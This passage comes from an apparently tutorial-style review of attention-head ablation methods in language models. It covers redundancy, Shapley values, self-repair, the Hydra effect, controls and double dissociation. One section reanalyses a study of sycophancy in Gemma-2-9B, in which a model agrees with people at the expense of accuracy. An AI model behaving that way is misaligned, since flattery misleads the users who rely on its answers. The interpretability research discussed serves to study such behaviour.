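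Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of the damage. A model that assigns equal probability to every token has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 for Llama 3. A perplexity of 1.48 million therefore means the model is confidently wrong, and part of the increase may reflect that confidence. Suppose the correct token's logit is 1 below that of its only plausible rival, which gives it a probability of 27%. Multiplying all the logits by 20 would reduce this probability to about two in a billion without changing the text that greedy decoding produces.

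The opposite error, overlooking the loss of a specific ability, matters more when comparing components. Ordinary Wikipedia text contains few tokens that depend on one fact thousands of tokens earlier, so a model could lose nearly all its ability to retrieve such facts with little change in perplexity. The 50 heads whose ablation eliminated correct answers on NoLiMa might look unimportant by this measure. A small rise in perplexity after an ablation is evidence against general breakdown, but it does not show that the model has kept every specific ability.

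## Necessary heads, redundant heads and compensation

An ablation that does no harm can be as hard to interpret as one that breaks the model. Testing heads one at a time can miss what they do together, as with Qin and colleagues' four critical neurons. A head may look useless because other heads perform the same function, because later parts of the model compensate for its loss, or because the test inputs didn't require its function.

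### Necessary for what?

A head is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. To make that claim testable, researchers have to name the behaviour, the inputs and the state of the rest of the model. Let $D(S)$ be the damage to a chosen behaviour, on chosen inputs, when researchers ablate the set of heads $S$. The intact model has $D(\varnothing) = 0$. For a single head $h$:

- $h$ is necessary if $D(\{h\})$ is large.
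- $h$ is redundant if $D(\{h\})$ is close to zero, but removing $h$ does considerable damage once certain other heads are gone.
- $h$ is idle if removing it makes no difference, whichever other heads are missing.

The same head can be necessary for completing one kind of sentence, redundant for another and idle in arithmetic. Its label also depends on what replaces its output, since zeroing a head can do harm that a better constant would avoid. Nobody can fully confirm that a head is idle, because that would require testing every combination of ablated heads, and even GPT-2 small's 144 heads have $2^{144}$ combinations.

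Early work on translation used "redundant" more loosely. Michel and colleagues zeroed, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part of their English–French model that reads the source sentence. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly ($p < 0.01$), and four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points. With 96 tests at that threshold, we would expect about one significant result by chance.

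They called a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if the score without it was comparable. That description covers both redundant and idle heads as defined above, but their results suggest that many of the heads were redundant. The effects of removing each of the 96 encoder heads alone add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU points. If these effects were independent, removing most of the heads should have done little harm, but BLEU fell to around 30 when they kept only 20% of them. Across the whole translation model, they could prune about 20% of the heads before performance dropped sharply, compared with about 40% in BERT.

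Most layers also worked with only their best head. The clearest exception was the last layer of encoder–decoder attention, which gives the model information from the source sentence as it generates text. Keeping only one head there lowered the score by 13.56 points.

Voita and colleagues reached a similar view of translation models in the same year. They argued that specialised heads contribute most to performance and that the rest can be pruned.

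To check whether such results carry over to other inputs, Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head test on a second set of texts for each model. The heads that mattered most on one set tended to matter on the other (the effects had a correlation of more than 0.5), although both sets tested the same task. They also pruned a smaller German–English model at different stages of training and found that the dispensable heads emerged during training. In the first two epochs, or passes through the training data, the damage grew in proportion to the share of heads pruned. From the tenth epoch onward, they could prune up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the score.

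### What two heads can do together

Suppose two toy models each have two heads, A and B, and complete failure counts as damage of 1. In the first model, either head is enough because both copy a name and the model needs only one copy. In the second, both heads are required, as when an induction head depends on a previous-token head.

In the first model, removing either head alone has no effect on performance, but removing both reduces it by 1. In the second, removing either head or both reduces performance by 1. Judged by single ablations, both heads would appear dispensable in the first model and essential in the second.

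The Shapley value is a common way to divide credit among parts that work together. It averages the extra damage from removing a head over every order in which researchers could remove the heads. With two heads there are only two orders, so

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(A) - D(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(AB) - D(B)\big]$$

If either head is enough, this gives $\frac{1}{2}(0) + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.5$. If both are required, it gives $\frac{1}{2}(1) + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.5$. The Shapley value is the same in both models, although the heads work together in opposite ways. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects does distinguish them:

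| Relation between A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Shapley value of each | Joint effect minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Both are required | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| They offset each other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Ablating redundant heads together has a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, because the damage appears only when the last copy is removed. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests that the heads depend on each other or offset each other.

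As an example of the last row, suppose head A raises a token's logit by 1, head B lowers it by 1, and any change in the logit, in either direction, counts as damage. Removing either head alone changes the logit by 1, but removing both leaves it unchanged.

If removing more heads never reduces the damage, the joint effect of removing two heads must be at least as large as the larger single effect, and therefore at least half the sum of the two single effects. A ratio of joint effect to sum below 0.5 means that removing one head undid part of the damage from removing the other.

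### Six pairs of heads in a sycophancy study

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, offer a good case for applying this. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate situations involving social pressure, and told Gemma to respond to 948 of them as one of several characters. Three of these were agreeable, for reasons of warmth, approval or fear of conflict. They then zeroed heads singly and together, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and the ablated model's predictions. For the character motivated by warmth, they report six pairs:

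| Heads removed (layer.head) | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Joint ÷ sum | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | Synergistic |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant |
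| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant |

Jain and colleagues label the lower three pairs redundant and describe heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as "mutually substitutable backup heads", but the toy models suggest otherwise. If two heads can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the sum of their individual effects. In all three pairs, removing both did much less damage than that sum.

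The ratios are also below 0.5, so the joint effects are smaller than the larger of the two single effects. The paper separately reports single effects of 0.005 for head 22.10 and 0.011 for head 22.11, and 0.004 for the pair. (The two single effects add up to 0.016, slightly less than the 0.019 in the pair results.) Removing both heads therefore left the model closer to its normal predictions than removing 22.11 alone. This looks like the fourth row of the toy table, in which two heads offset each other.

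The "synergistic" label is also doubtful because, for small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, shifting one logit by 0.2 produces a divergence of about 0.005, while shifting it by 0.4 produces about 0.020. So if two heads each cause a shift of 0.2 in the same direction, the joint divergence is twice the sum of the separate divergences, even though the shifts only add.

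More generally, let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the changes in the logits from removing each head. If the changes add when both heads are gone, then for small changes

$$\frac{D(AB)}{D(A) + D(B)} \approx 1 + \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\delta_A, \delta_B)}{\mathrm{Var}(\delta_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\delta_B)}$$

The variances and the covariance are calculated over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Without any interaction between the heads, the ratio can be anywhere from 0 to 2, and all six pairs fall within that range. The upper three pairs may simply push the predictions in similar directions, and the lower three in opposing ones.

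Jain and colleagues found that, for the warmth character, the effects of removing six heads one at a time add up to 0.032, but removing all six together had an effect of only 0.006. They conclude that the heads compensate for each other almost entirely. But the heads cannot compensate for each other when all six are missing. Either other components compensated, or the effects of the six removals largely cancelled out.

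A signed measure would help to settle this, such as the logit of a word that expresses agreement minus the logit of one that expresses disagreement. If removing one head raises this difference, removing the other lowers it, and removing both leaves it nearly unchanged, then the two heads offset each other. The existing measurements cover only next-token predictions, so they also don't show whether any of these ablations makes the model's full answers less sycophantic.

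### From single heads to sets

A fuller test of a group of heads has four steps:

1. Ablate each head alone. This finds heads that are necessary by themselves.
2. Ablate pairs of candidate heads, and compare each joint effect with the single effects.
3. Ablate the candidates cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and compare the curve with one for control heads in the same layers.
4. Keep only the candidates, replace the output of every other head, and check whether the behaviour survives.

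Testing every pair of heads is rarely practical, since a model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. A shortlist of 20 heads has only 190. The shortlist should not depend only on the results of removing heads one at a time, because redundant heads have little effect when removed alone. Ranking heads by how much their outputs contribute to the correct answer in the intact model can find some of them.

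The fourth step tests sufficiency. In the toy model where either head is enough, keeping only A preserves the behaviour, but in the one where both are required, A and B must both be kept. Zeros are a poor replacement here, since zeroing hundreds of heads could break the model even if the candidates are sufficient. Means or optimal constants would test the candidates more fairly.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) carried out the cumulative step well with Llama3-70B in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt contained two complete sequences of arbitrary tokens and an incomplete third, all following the same pattern, either ABA or ABB. For instance, the correct token after "cat dog cat", "sun pen sun" and "key cup" is "key". The model completed 95% of these sequences correctly.

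Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads do this in turn. Heads in early layers represent each token by its role, A or B. Heads in intermediate layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers find the token with that role in the current sequence.

They ranked the heads by how much the model's preference between two answers shifted when they copied a head's output from one prompt into another. For example, the third word is "cat" in both "cat dog cat, key cup" and "dog cat cat, cup key", but it repeats the first word in one prompt and the second word in the other. If a head represents the pattern rather than the word, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should push the answer from "key" towards "cup". If the model prefers "key" by 4 logits before the copy and by 1 after it, the head scores 3.

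They removed heads in order of this score, one group at a time, on 20 prompts that they had not used for the ranking. As a control, they removed the same number of heads from the same layers, choosing the lowest-scoring head each time. For all three groups, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In the control, it fell to zero only after they had removed almost all heads.

Matching by layer matters because heads in some layers, especially the first few, tend to be more important for every task. Yang and colleagues' control shows that removing just any heads from these layers doesn't have the same effect. However, the lowest-scoring heads may include the least active ones, so random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control. The paper also doesn't state what replaced the removed heads' outputs.

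As in the study by Katzy and colleagues, the drop to zero suggests broader damage, because a model that had lost only the ability to tell ABA from ABB could still give the right token a probability of about 0.5. Testing the same ablated model on an unrelated task would help locate the damage.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient. The cumulative test supports necessity under their ablation. As evidence for sufficiency, they copy outputs between prompts, which shows that a head can change the answer while the rest of the model is working. They did not keep only these heads and replace the others, so their results do not show that the three groups can do the task by themselves.

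### When later components change

Redundant heads may all be active in the intact model and together raise the correct token's logit more than necessary. Removing one then lowers the logit but leaves the answer unchanged. In self-repair, by contrast, later components in the same forward pass change their outputs after the ablation, which offsets part of the drop in the logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this by comparing two quantities. The direct effect, $\text{DE}_h$, is what a head itself contributes to the correct token's logit. The other is the change in the token's actual logit when they ablate the head:

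$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit and the output that replaces it during ablation adds nothing, so its direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the model has surplus heads but their outputs don't change after the ablation, the logit falls by the full 0.5 and self-repair is zero. If the logit falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, meaning that the ablation also disrupted later components that would otherwise have raised the logit.

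The first known case of compensation came from indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about two people with the right name. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that a few "name mover" heads copy the name into the output. When they removed these heads, other heads in later layers, which they called "backup name movers", took over part of the copying.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined what happens in later heads when the three main name movers are missing. For each later head $c$, they measured its contribution to the logit difference between the two names before the ablation, $x_c$, and after it, $y_c$. The head's share of the self-repair is

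$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_{i} (y_i - x_i)}$$

Two heads that normally work against the name movers accounted for 39%. One is head 7 in layer 10, which could explain the extra repetition in the GPT-2 project. McDougall and colleagues call its function copy suppression. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict another "love". Because that word is already in the text, the head lowers the prediction, which makes "war" more likely. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of the name, so the two heads attend to the name less and suppress it less.

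The backup heads reduce the damage by a different mechanism. When the name movers are missing, the backup heads attend more to the name and raise its logit. The other mechanism weakens the suppression of that logit.

It is less clear how the loss of the name movers triggers the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues took the name movers' output, removed the direction that directly raises the name's logit, and passed the result to the later heads. The contributions of most backup heads hardly changed, so these heads must respond mainly to some other part of the name movers' output.

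### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation on a larger scale in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They replaced the outputs of whole attention layers, not single heads, with outputs taken from other prompts. They tested this on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

In their examples, removing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention block of layer 20 add more to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The other later attention blocks hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. At that rate, removing a layer that contributed 2.0 to the logit would lower the logit by about 0.6.

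The split of compensation between attention blocks and MLPs depended on depth. After ablations in early layers, changes in later attention blocks accounted for a considerable part of the compensation. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that reduced their opposition.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout during training might explain backup heads. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. They speculate that training itself sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would reward robustness, but they did not test this.

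With compensation of this kind, an ablation measures a component's net contribution, which includes the responses of later components. For example, an attention block might add 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP might respond by subtracting 0.7. Removing the attention block also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is the block's true net contribution. The formula gives a self-repair of 0.7, even though no other component has replaced the block's contribution.

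Now suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit, and a normally inactive backup head adds 0.7 once the first is ablated. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the first head supplied the whole 1.0 in the intact model. The self-repair score is the same in both cases, so researchers have to compare the later component's contribution before and after the ablation. A negative contribution that shrinks indicates the first case, and a positive one that grows indicates a backup head.

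### How complete and reliable is self-repair?

These early results came from narrow tasks or from ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in several small models on general text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They replaced each head's output with its output on an unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in every model family they tested.

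The repair was incomplete on average, and it varied greatly from token to token. Some tokens showed hardly any repair, while on others the later components overcorrected and gave the correct token a higher logit than before. For some heads with a clear direct effect, that effect did not predict at all how much damage removing the head would do. A rule such as "the model repairs 70% of the loss" would therefore poorly predict what happens on any one token.

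Part of the effect comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the numbers by which the intact and the ablated model divide the stream before computing the logits. For a head that can affect nothing else on the way to the output,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

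Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, a head's direct effect drops by 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31. The 2% change in scale has offset 0.19 of the 0.5 drop, although no later head or MLP has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation, and all of them under zero ablation. Zeroing another head could raise the correct token's logit even when that head had been supporting the token. Holding the scale at its original value during an ablation removes this source of apparent repair.

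Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They clipped each token's figure to between 0% and 100% because the raw values were too extreme to interpret, and they call the result a rough indication. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as a share of the self-repair itself, which is a different quantity. A safer conclusion is just that normalisation has a noticeable effect.

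Some of the remaining repair came from a few MLP neurons. When head 8 in layer 30 of Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that contributed most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens with the strongest repair. There may therefore be no fixed set of backup components to remove along with a head.

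The iterative inference hypothesis is one proposed explanation for why models can compensate for a missing head. It holds that the residual stream carries a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces whatever error remains. On this account, an early head that does a task also leaves a signal that the task is complete. If the head is ablated, that signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, which suggests that they are ordinary copying heads that don't normally copy on the original task because earlier heads have already done so.

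They also list evidence against the proposal. They note informally that, in their experience, previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. This matters for studies of copying, where a small ablation effect may be more likely to mean that other induction heads are active than that a later component has taken over.

### Does compensation last through a long answer?

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass. If researchers keep a head switched off while the model writes 500 tokens, later components have to compensate 500 times, with the same opportunity to do so on each pass. None of these studies of self-repair tracked the effect during free-running generation, and McGrath and colleagues list the role of sequence length as an open question.

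The protection probably weakens over a long text, because incomplete repair leaves a small loss at every step and small error rates add up. If compensation cut the error rate from 2% to 0.6% per token, and errors were independent, the share of 200-token answers without an error would rise from about 2% to only 30%.

Compensation may also leave the KV cache damaged. A later component may restore the logit of the next token without restoring the information that the missing head would have left for future tokens. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the Hydra effect might replace only the lost contribution to the output, or might also replace the features that later layers would have used. In the first case, the next token would be correct, but the cached keys and values would still be damaged.

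An experiment could separate these effects by measuring self-repair twice at token 500 of a fixed text, first with the head ablated in that pass only, and then with it ablated in every pass since the start of the answer. Less self-repair in the second case would mean that damage in the cache weakens the compensation. Repeating the measurement on text that the ablated model wrote itself could show whether the model's own mistakes weaken compensation further.

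Results on complete outputs offer only indirect evidence. Michel and colleagues' model generated its own translations, and removing any one encoder head left most of them intact. Mishra's reasoning models solved mathematics problems almost as well without their lowest-ranked heads. In both cases the effects of ablation did not build up enough to ruin the text, but neither study measured whether other heads compensated, or whether the removed heads were redundant or had no role in the task.

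### Heads with nothing to do

A test can easily miss a head's effect. For example, removing the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small will change little if the test prompts rarely lead earlier layers to predict a word that is already in the text. McDougall and colleagues found that 5% of the predictions in ordinary web text accounted for half of this head's contribution to lower loss, so an average over a small set of prompts could make it look dispensable.

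Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on the 2% of tokens where each head had its highest direct effect. If they had averaged over all tokens, a head that does nothing on most of them would have seemed to need no repair, and the average would have shown little about what happens on the tokens where the head does have an effect.

Attention patterns do not reliably show which heads are idle. A head that places nearly all its attention weight on an attention sink usually writes little, so it is a reasonable candidate for an idle head. But in the sycophancy study, head 12 of layer 26 changed its attention more than any other head when the model took on an agreeable character, and removing it barely affected the predictions. Head 7 of layer 30 did not stand out on any of six measures of attention and output size, yet ablating it had one of the most distinctive effects.

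It is better to measure what the head writes. Three explanations for a harmless single ablation then lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What the head writes in the intact model | Correct token's logit after removing the head | Removing the right other heads as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus support | Clear support for the answer | Falls, but the answer still leads | The answer fails |
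| Compensation by backup heads | Clear support for the answer | Falls by much less than the head's direct effect | The answer fails |
| Idle head | Little that varies with the input | Hardly changes | Removing this head adds no damage |

The second column needs careful reading because a head can also contribute indirectly. For example, a previous-token head may add nothing useful to the logits itself, but an induction head depends on it. Before calling a head idle, researchers should check whether its output differs from its usual average at any position, including positions in the prompt.

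Researchers can then search a large, varied collection of text for passages where the head writes most strongly, and repeat the ablation on those passages. If removing the head now damages the model's output, the head was idle on the original inputs but is necessary on the new ones. If the head writes strongly and removing it still does no harm, the next step is to remove it together with other heads that write similar outputs.

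## What a failure shows about a head's function

Suppose researchers remove a head, the model stops copying names correctly, and they conclude that the head copies names. That conclusion goes well beyond what they saw. It rests on five premises:

1. The researchers removed only this head.
2. The model failed because it lacked the head's contribution, and not because the replacement created internal values that never occurred in training.
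3. Removing an arbitrary head would not have done the same damage.
4. The damage is specific to copying names.
5. The head copies the name itself, rather than supplying something that the copying needs.

Any of these can be false even when the model's output has clearly failed, and they need different tests.

### Removing one part changes the others

A coding error can make researchers remove more than they intended. Huang, for example, found a hook that zeroed a mixture of all the heads in a layer. Checking the code solves this problem, but removing exactly one part still changes how the other parts behave, which is harder to deal with.

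In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a talk recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory gives the example of a radio that howls after someone takes a part out. The howl comes from what he calls a "modified total system", in which the remaining parts work in a different internal environment, so it doesn't show that the missing part was a howl suppressor. He first made this argument at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence, against neurologists who assumed that a damaged brain region had been preventing the symptoms that appeared after its loss.

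Ablating a head changes the residual stream that later components read, and some later heads and MLPs partly compensate for the loss. Researchers can measure how much of a failure comes from these later changes by saving the outputs of all later components in the intact run, then subtracting the head's term from the final sum while keeping the saved outputs and the original normalisation. If the model fails only when later components can change in response to the ablation, the explanation has to include them. The head may still be important, since a previous-token head also affects the output through a later head.

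The value that replaces a head's output can also cause the failure by itself. Huang used zeros throughout and warns that this may account for part of the measured effect. Repeating the ablation with the head's mean output, and with its outputs from other prompts, would test this. If all three replacements cause the same failure, the most likely cause is the loss of information about the prompt.

### Would another head have done the same?

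When Mishra removed a randomly chosen head, performance fell by 45 points, so a large loss may not distinguish one head from others. A claim about one head therefore needs a comparison with other heads. Researchers who test every head and report the largest effects also need to check them on fresh data, because some of those heads will have ranked highest by chance.

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small addresses both problems. As in the comparison of hooks, the model completes a repeated sequence of four words. Huang generated 200 prompts and, before measuring any effects, split them into a discovery half, used only to choose heads, and a held-out half, used only to test them. Huang again zeroed one head at a time and measured the fall in the correct word's log-probability.

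The five heads with the largest effects in the discovery half were heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11. Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 layer-matched sets. Each layer-matched set also had three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11, but none of the selected heads.

| Heads removed, one at a time | Average fall in log-probability, held-out half | Interval |
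|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

The unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms. A fall of 0.412 nats means that removing one of the selected heads typically cut the correct word's probability by about a third. None of the control sets did as much damage. With $B$ control sets, of which $k$ match or exceed the selected heads, the p-value is

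$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Here that is $1/1001$, or about 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 sets. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so the choice of heads depended little on the particular examples.

The 2,000 control sets needed no extra runs of the model, because Huang had already measured each head's effect alone and took the effect of a set to be the average over its members. But Huang never removed the five heads together, so the result doesn't show how their effects combine.

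This is good evidence that the selected heads matter more for the copying task than others in the same layers. The result held in a rerun with 500 examples per task ($p = 0.001$ against both controls) and in DistilGPT2, where the average fall was 0.586 nats. But both models belong to the same family, and Huang used only one split into halves.

### Specific damage, and tasks that cannot show it

Even if ablating these heads has a larger effect than ablating matched controls, the effect may not be specific to the task, because the heads could matter for everything the model does. To test this, Huang used a second task with prompts such as "Q: 7+5=", where both numbers were between 1 and 20.

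GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the arithmetic prompts. Accuracy is a poor measure on both tasks. It is already zero on arithmetic, so no ablation can lower it there. If researchers compared accuracy on the two tasks, any head whose removal harmed copying would seem to affect only copying.

When accuracy on an easy control task is near 100%, removing a head could lower the correct word's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing accuracy. The model can therefore seem unharmed on that task even when the ablation has considerably weakened its ability to do it.

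Log-probability can still move in both cases, so Huang used it for the comparison. Huang measured the specificity of each set of heads as the average fall on copying minus the average fall on arithmetic. The selected heads scored 0.139 nats, while the random sets averaged 0.011, with the middle 90% between −0.130 and 0.163 ($p = 0.078$). In the larger rerun, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting whatever it showed, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$).

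In GPT-2 small, removing the selected heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by 0.273 nats (0.412 − 0.139), about two-thirds of the effect on copying. Much of the damage may therefore be general disruption. In DistilGPT2, the difference between the effects on copying and arithmetic was much larger, at 0.492 nats ($p = 0.001$), and the log-probability of the correct sums fell by only about 0.09 nats.

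Arithmetic is an awkward control, though, because these models can't do it. The average log-probability of −7.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.06% for the right answer. A further fall might reflect a change in which numbers the model expects after an equals sign, but it can't mean that the model has lost the ability to add. A loss of 0.27 nats from such a low probability also isn't clearly comparable with the same loss on a task that the model does well. A better control would be a task of similar length that the intact model gets right perhaps 70% to 90% of the time, so that accuracy could rise or fall. Huang tried only one control task, and several of this kind would be better still.

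### A ladder of causal claims

Huang ranks the claims researchers make about a component from weakest to strongest. The table applies this ranking to a head that might copy names, using illustrative descriptions.

| Claim | What it would mean for the head |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Its attention or output changes when the model copies a name |
| Decodability | A trained classifier can read the name from its output |
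| Intervention effect | Removing it harms copying, on new data, more than removing matched heads |
| Specific causal contribution | Removing it harms copying more than it harms comparable tasks |
| Mechanistic role | It finds the name in the text and writes it into the residual stream |

On this scale, the evidence on the five heads in GPT-2 small reaches the level of an intervention effect. The arithmetic results are too inconsistent to support a specific causal contribution, and Huang explicitly declines to claim that the heads carry out induction.

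At least three of the heads also can't be standard induction heads, because they are in layer 0 and standard induction relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. They more likely prepare something that later heads use, such as a clearer representation of each word.

Establishing a head's mechanistic role requires evidence beyond ablation. Huang mentions activation patching, analysis of how a head's output depends on the input, and interventions that change the output in only one direction. These methods can test a prediction about what the head writes, whereas an ablation shows only what happens without the head.

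### Performing a task or supplying what it needs

The difference between a specific effect and a mechanistic role is easiest to see in a machine that engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. They treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the processor's behaviours, then damaged each transistor in turn and recorded whether the processor could still draw each game's first frame.

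| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

Damaging any one of the 186 transistors in the third row stops one game and spares two others, so these transistors pass a demanding test of specificity. Even so, Jonas and Kording point out that no transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, and a game fails if it needs a circuit that no longer works. The other two games may not have used that circuit before their first frame.

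So researchers can mislabel what a part does even when the lesion is exact, repeatable and specific. The whole machine draws a frame of Donkey Kong. Similarly, a single head is unlikely to solve school mathematics problems by itself, even if removing it harms only mathematics. The head might attend to the first number in a sum, which a test on other subjects would rarely require.

Two details of the experiment have close parallels in head ablation. Jonas and Kording damaged a transistor by forcing it permanently on, which sends a signal through the circuit instead of removing one. Forcing transistors off might have identified different ones, just as replacing a head's output with zeros can identify different heads than replacing it with its mean. Checking whether the game draws one frame is also a coarse test, because a game that crashed a second later would count as unharmed.

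"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that lesions would be more informative if the processor ran only one operation, such as the same sum at every step. Neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that isolates one process, but language model researchers can write whatever prompts they like. For example, a prompt of repeated random words leaves a model little to do except copy.

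Counterfactual ablation is the most direct way to tell whether a head supplies specific information or only signals what kind of word should come next. If a head writes the name "Mary" into the residual stream, replacing its output with its output from the same prompt about "Susan" should make the model write "Susan". If the head only signals that some name should come next, the model should still write "Mary" after the swap, even though removing the head breaks the sentence. A successful swap doesn't show which later components use the information, but it supports a much more definite claim than zeroing the head does.

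### Double dissociation and its critics

Neuropsychologists study how brain damage affects mental abilities, and have long argued about how much it reveals. If a patient can read but not name objects, the reason may just be that naming is harder. They therefore look for a second patient who can name objects but not read. Together, the two cases form a double dissociation, which many neuropsychologists have taken as strong evidence that the two abilities depend on separate modules.

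The equivalent for heads would be that removing head A harms copying but not arithmetic, while removing head B does the reverse. One task being more fragile than the other could not explain both results.

A double dissociation is much weaker evidence for separate modules. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, give the example of an athlete with blisters. Blisters in one place make it impossible to throw a javelin but hardly affect rope climbing, and blisters in a slightly different place have the opposite effect, even though both activities use the same hand. They also damaged a simple electrical system part by part, and concluded that even when a system has modules, double dissociations will typically not reveal them.

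The same thing happens in neural networks. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that processed abstract and concrete words using feed-forward connections, which carry information in one direction, and recurrent connections, which feed the network's activity back into it. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete words, even though the network had no module for either kind of word.

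Selection can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports them in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the two tails of an ordinary bell curve of performance. This is a serious risk when there are many heads to choose from. Suppose that none of a model's 1,024 heads matters for either of two tasks, and that chance alone makes each score vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ablating about 23 of the heads will then appear to lower the copying score by more than 4 points, and ablating about 23 others will appear to do the same to the arithmetic score. Picking one head from each group would produce a spurious double dissociation.

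Retesting the chosen heads on held-out prompts would expose that mistake, because chance effects would not repeat. It would not expose the mistake about abstract and concrete words, because that difference was real and only the interpretation was wrong.

*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* explains that the traditional argument from double dissociations assumes a system of discrete components, each with its own function. Heads are discrete in that researchers can remove one without changing the others in the same layer, but training does not limit each head to one function. A double dissociation between two heads is therefore good evidence that two tasks depend on them to different degrees, but weak evidence that either head is a module for its task.

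### What changes when the damage is reversible

Much of the difficulty in interpreting brain lesions comes from things researchers can't control. They rarely have good measurements from before the injury, and they see only the patients who come to them. The damage affects whatever tissue was in the way, and healthy regions may take over lost functions in the following months.

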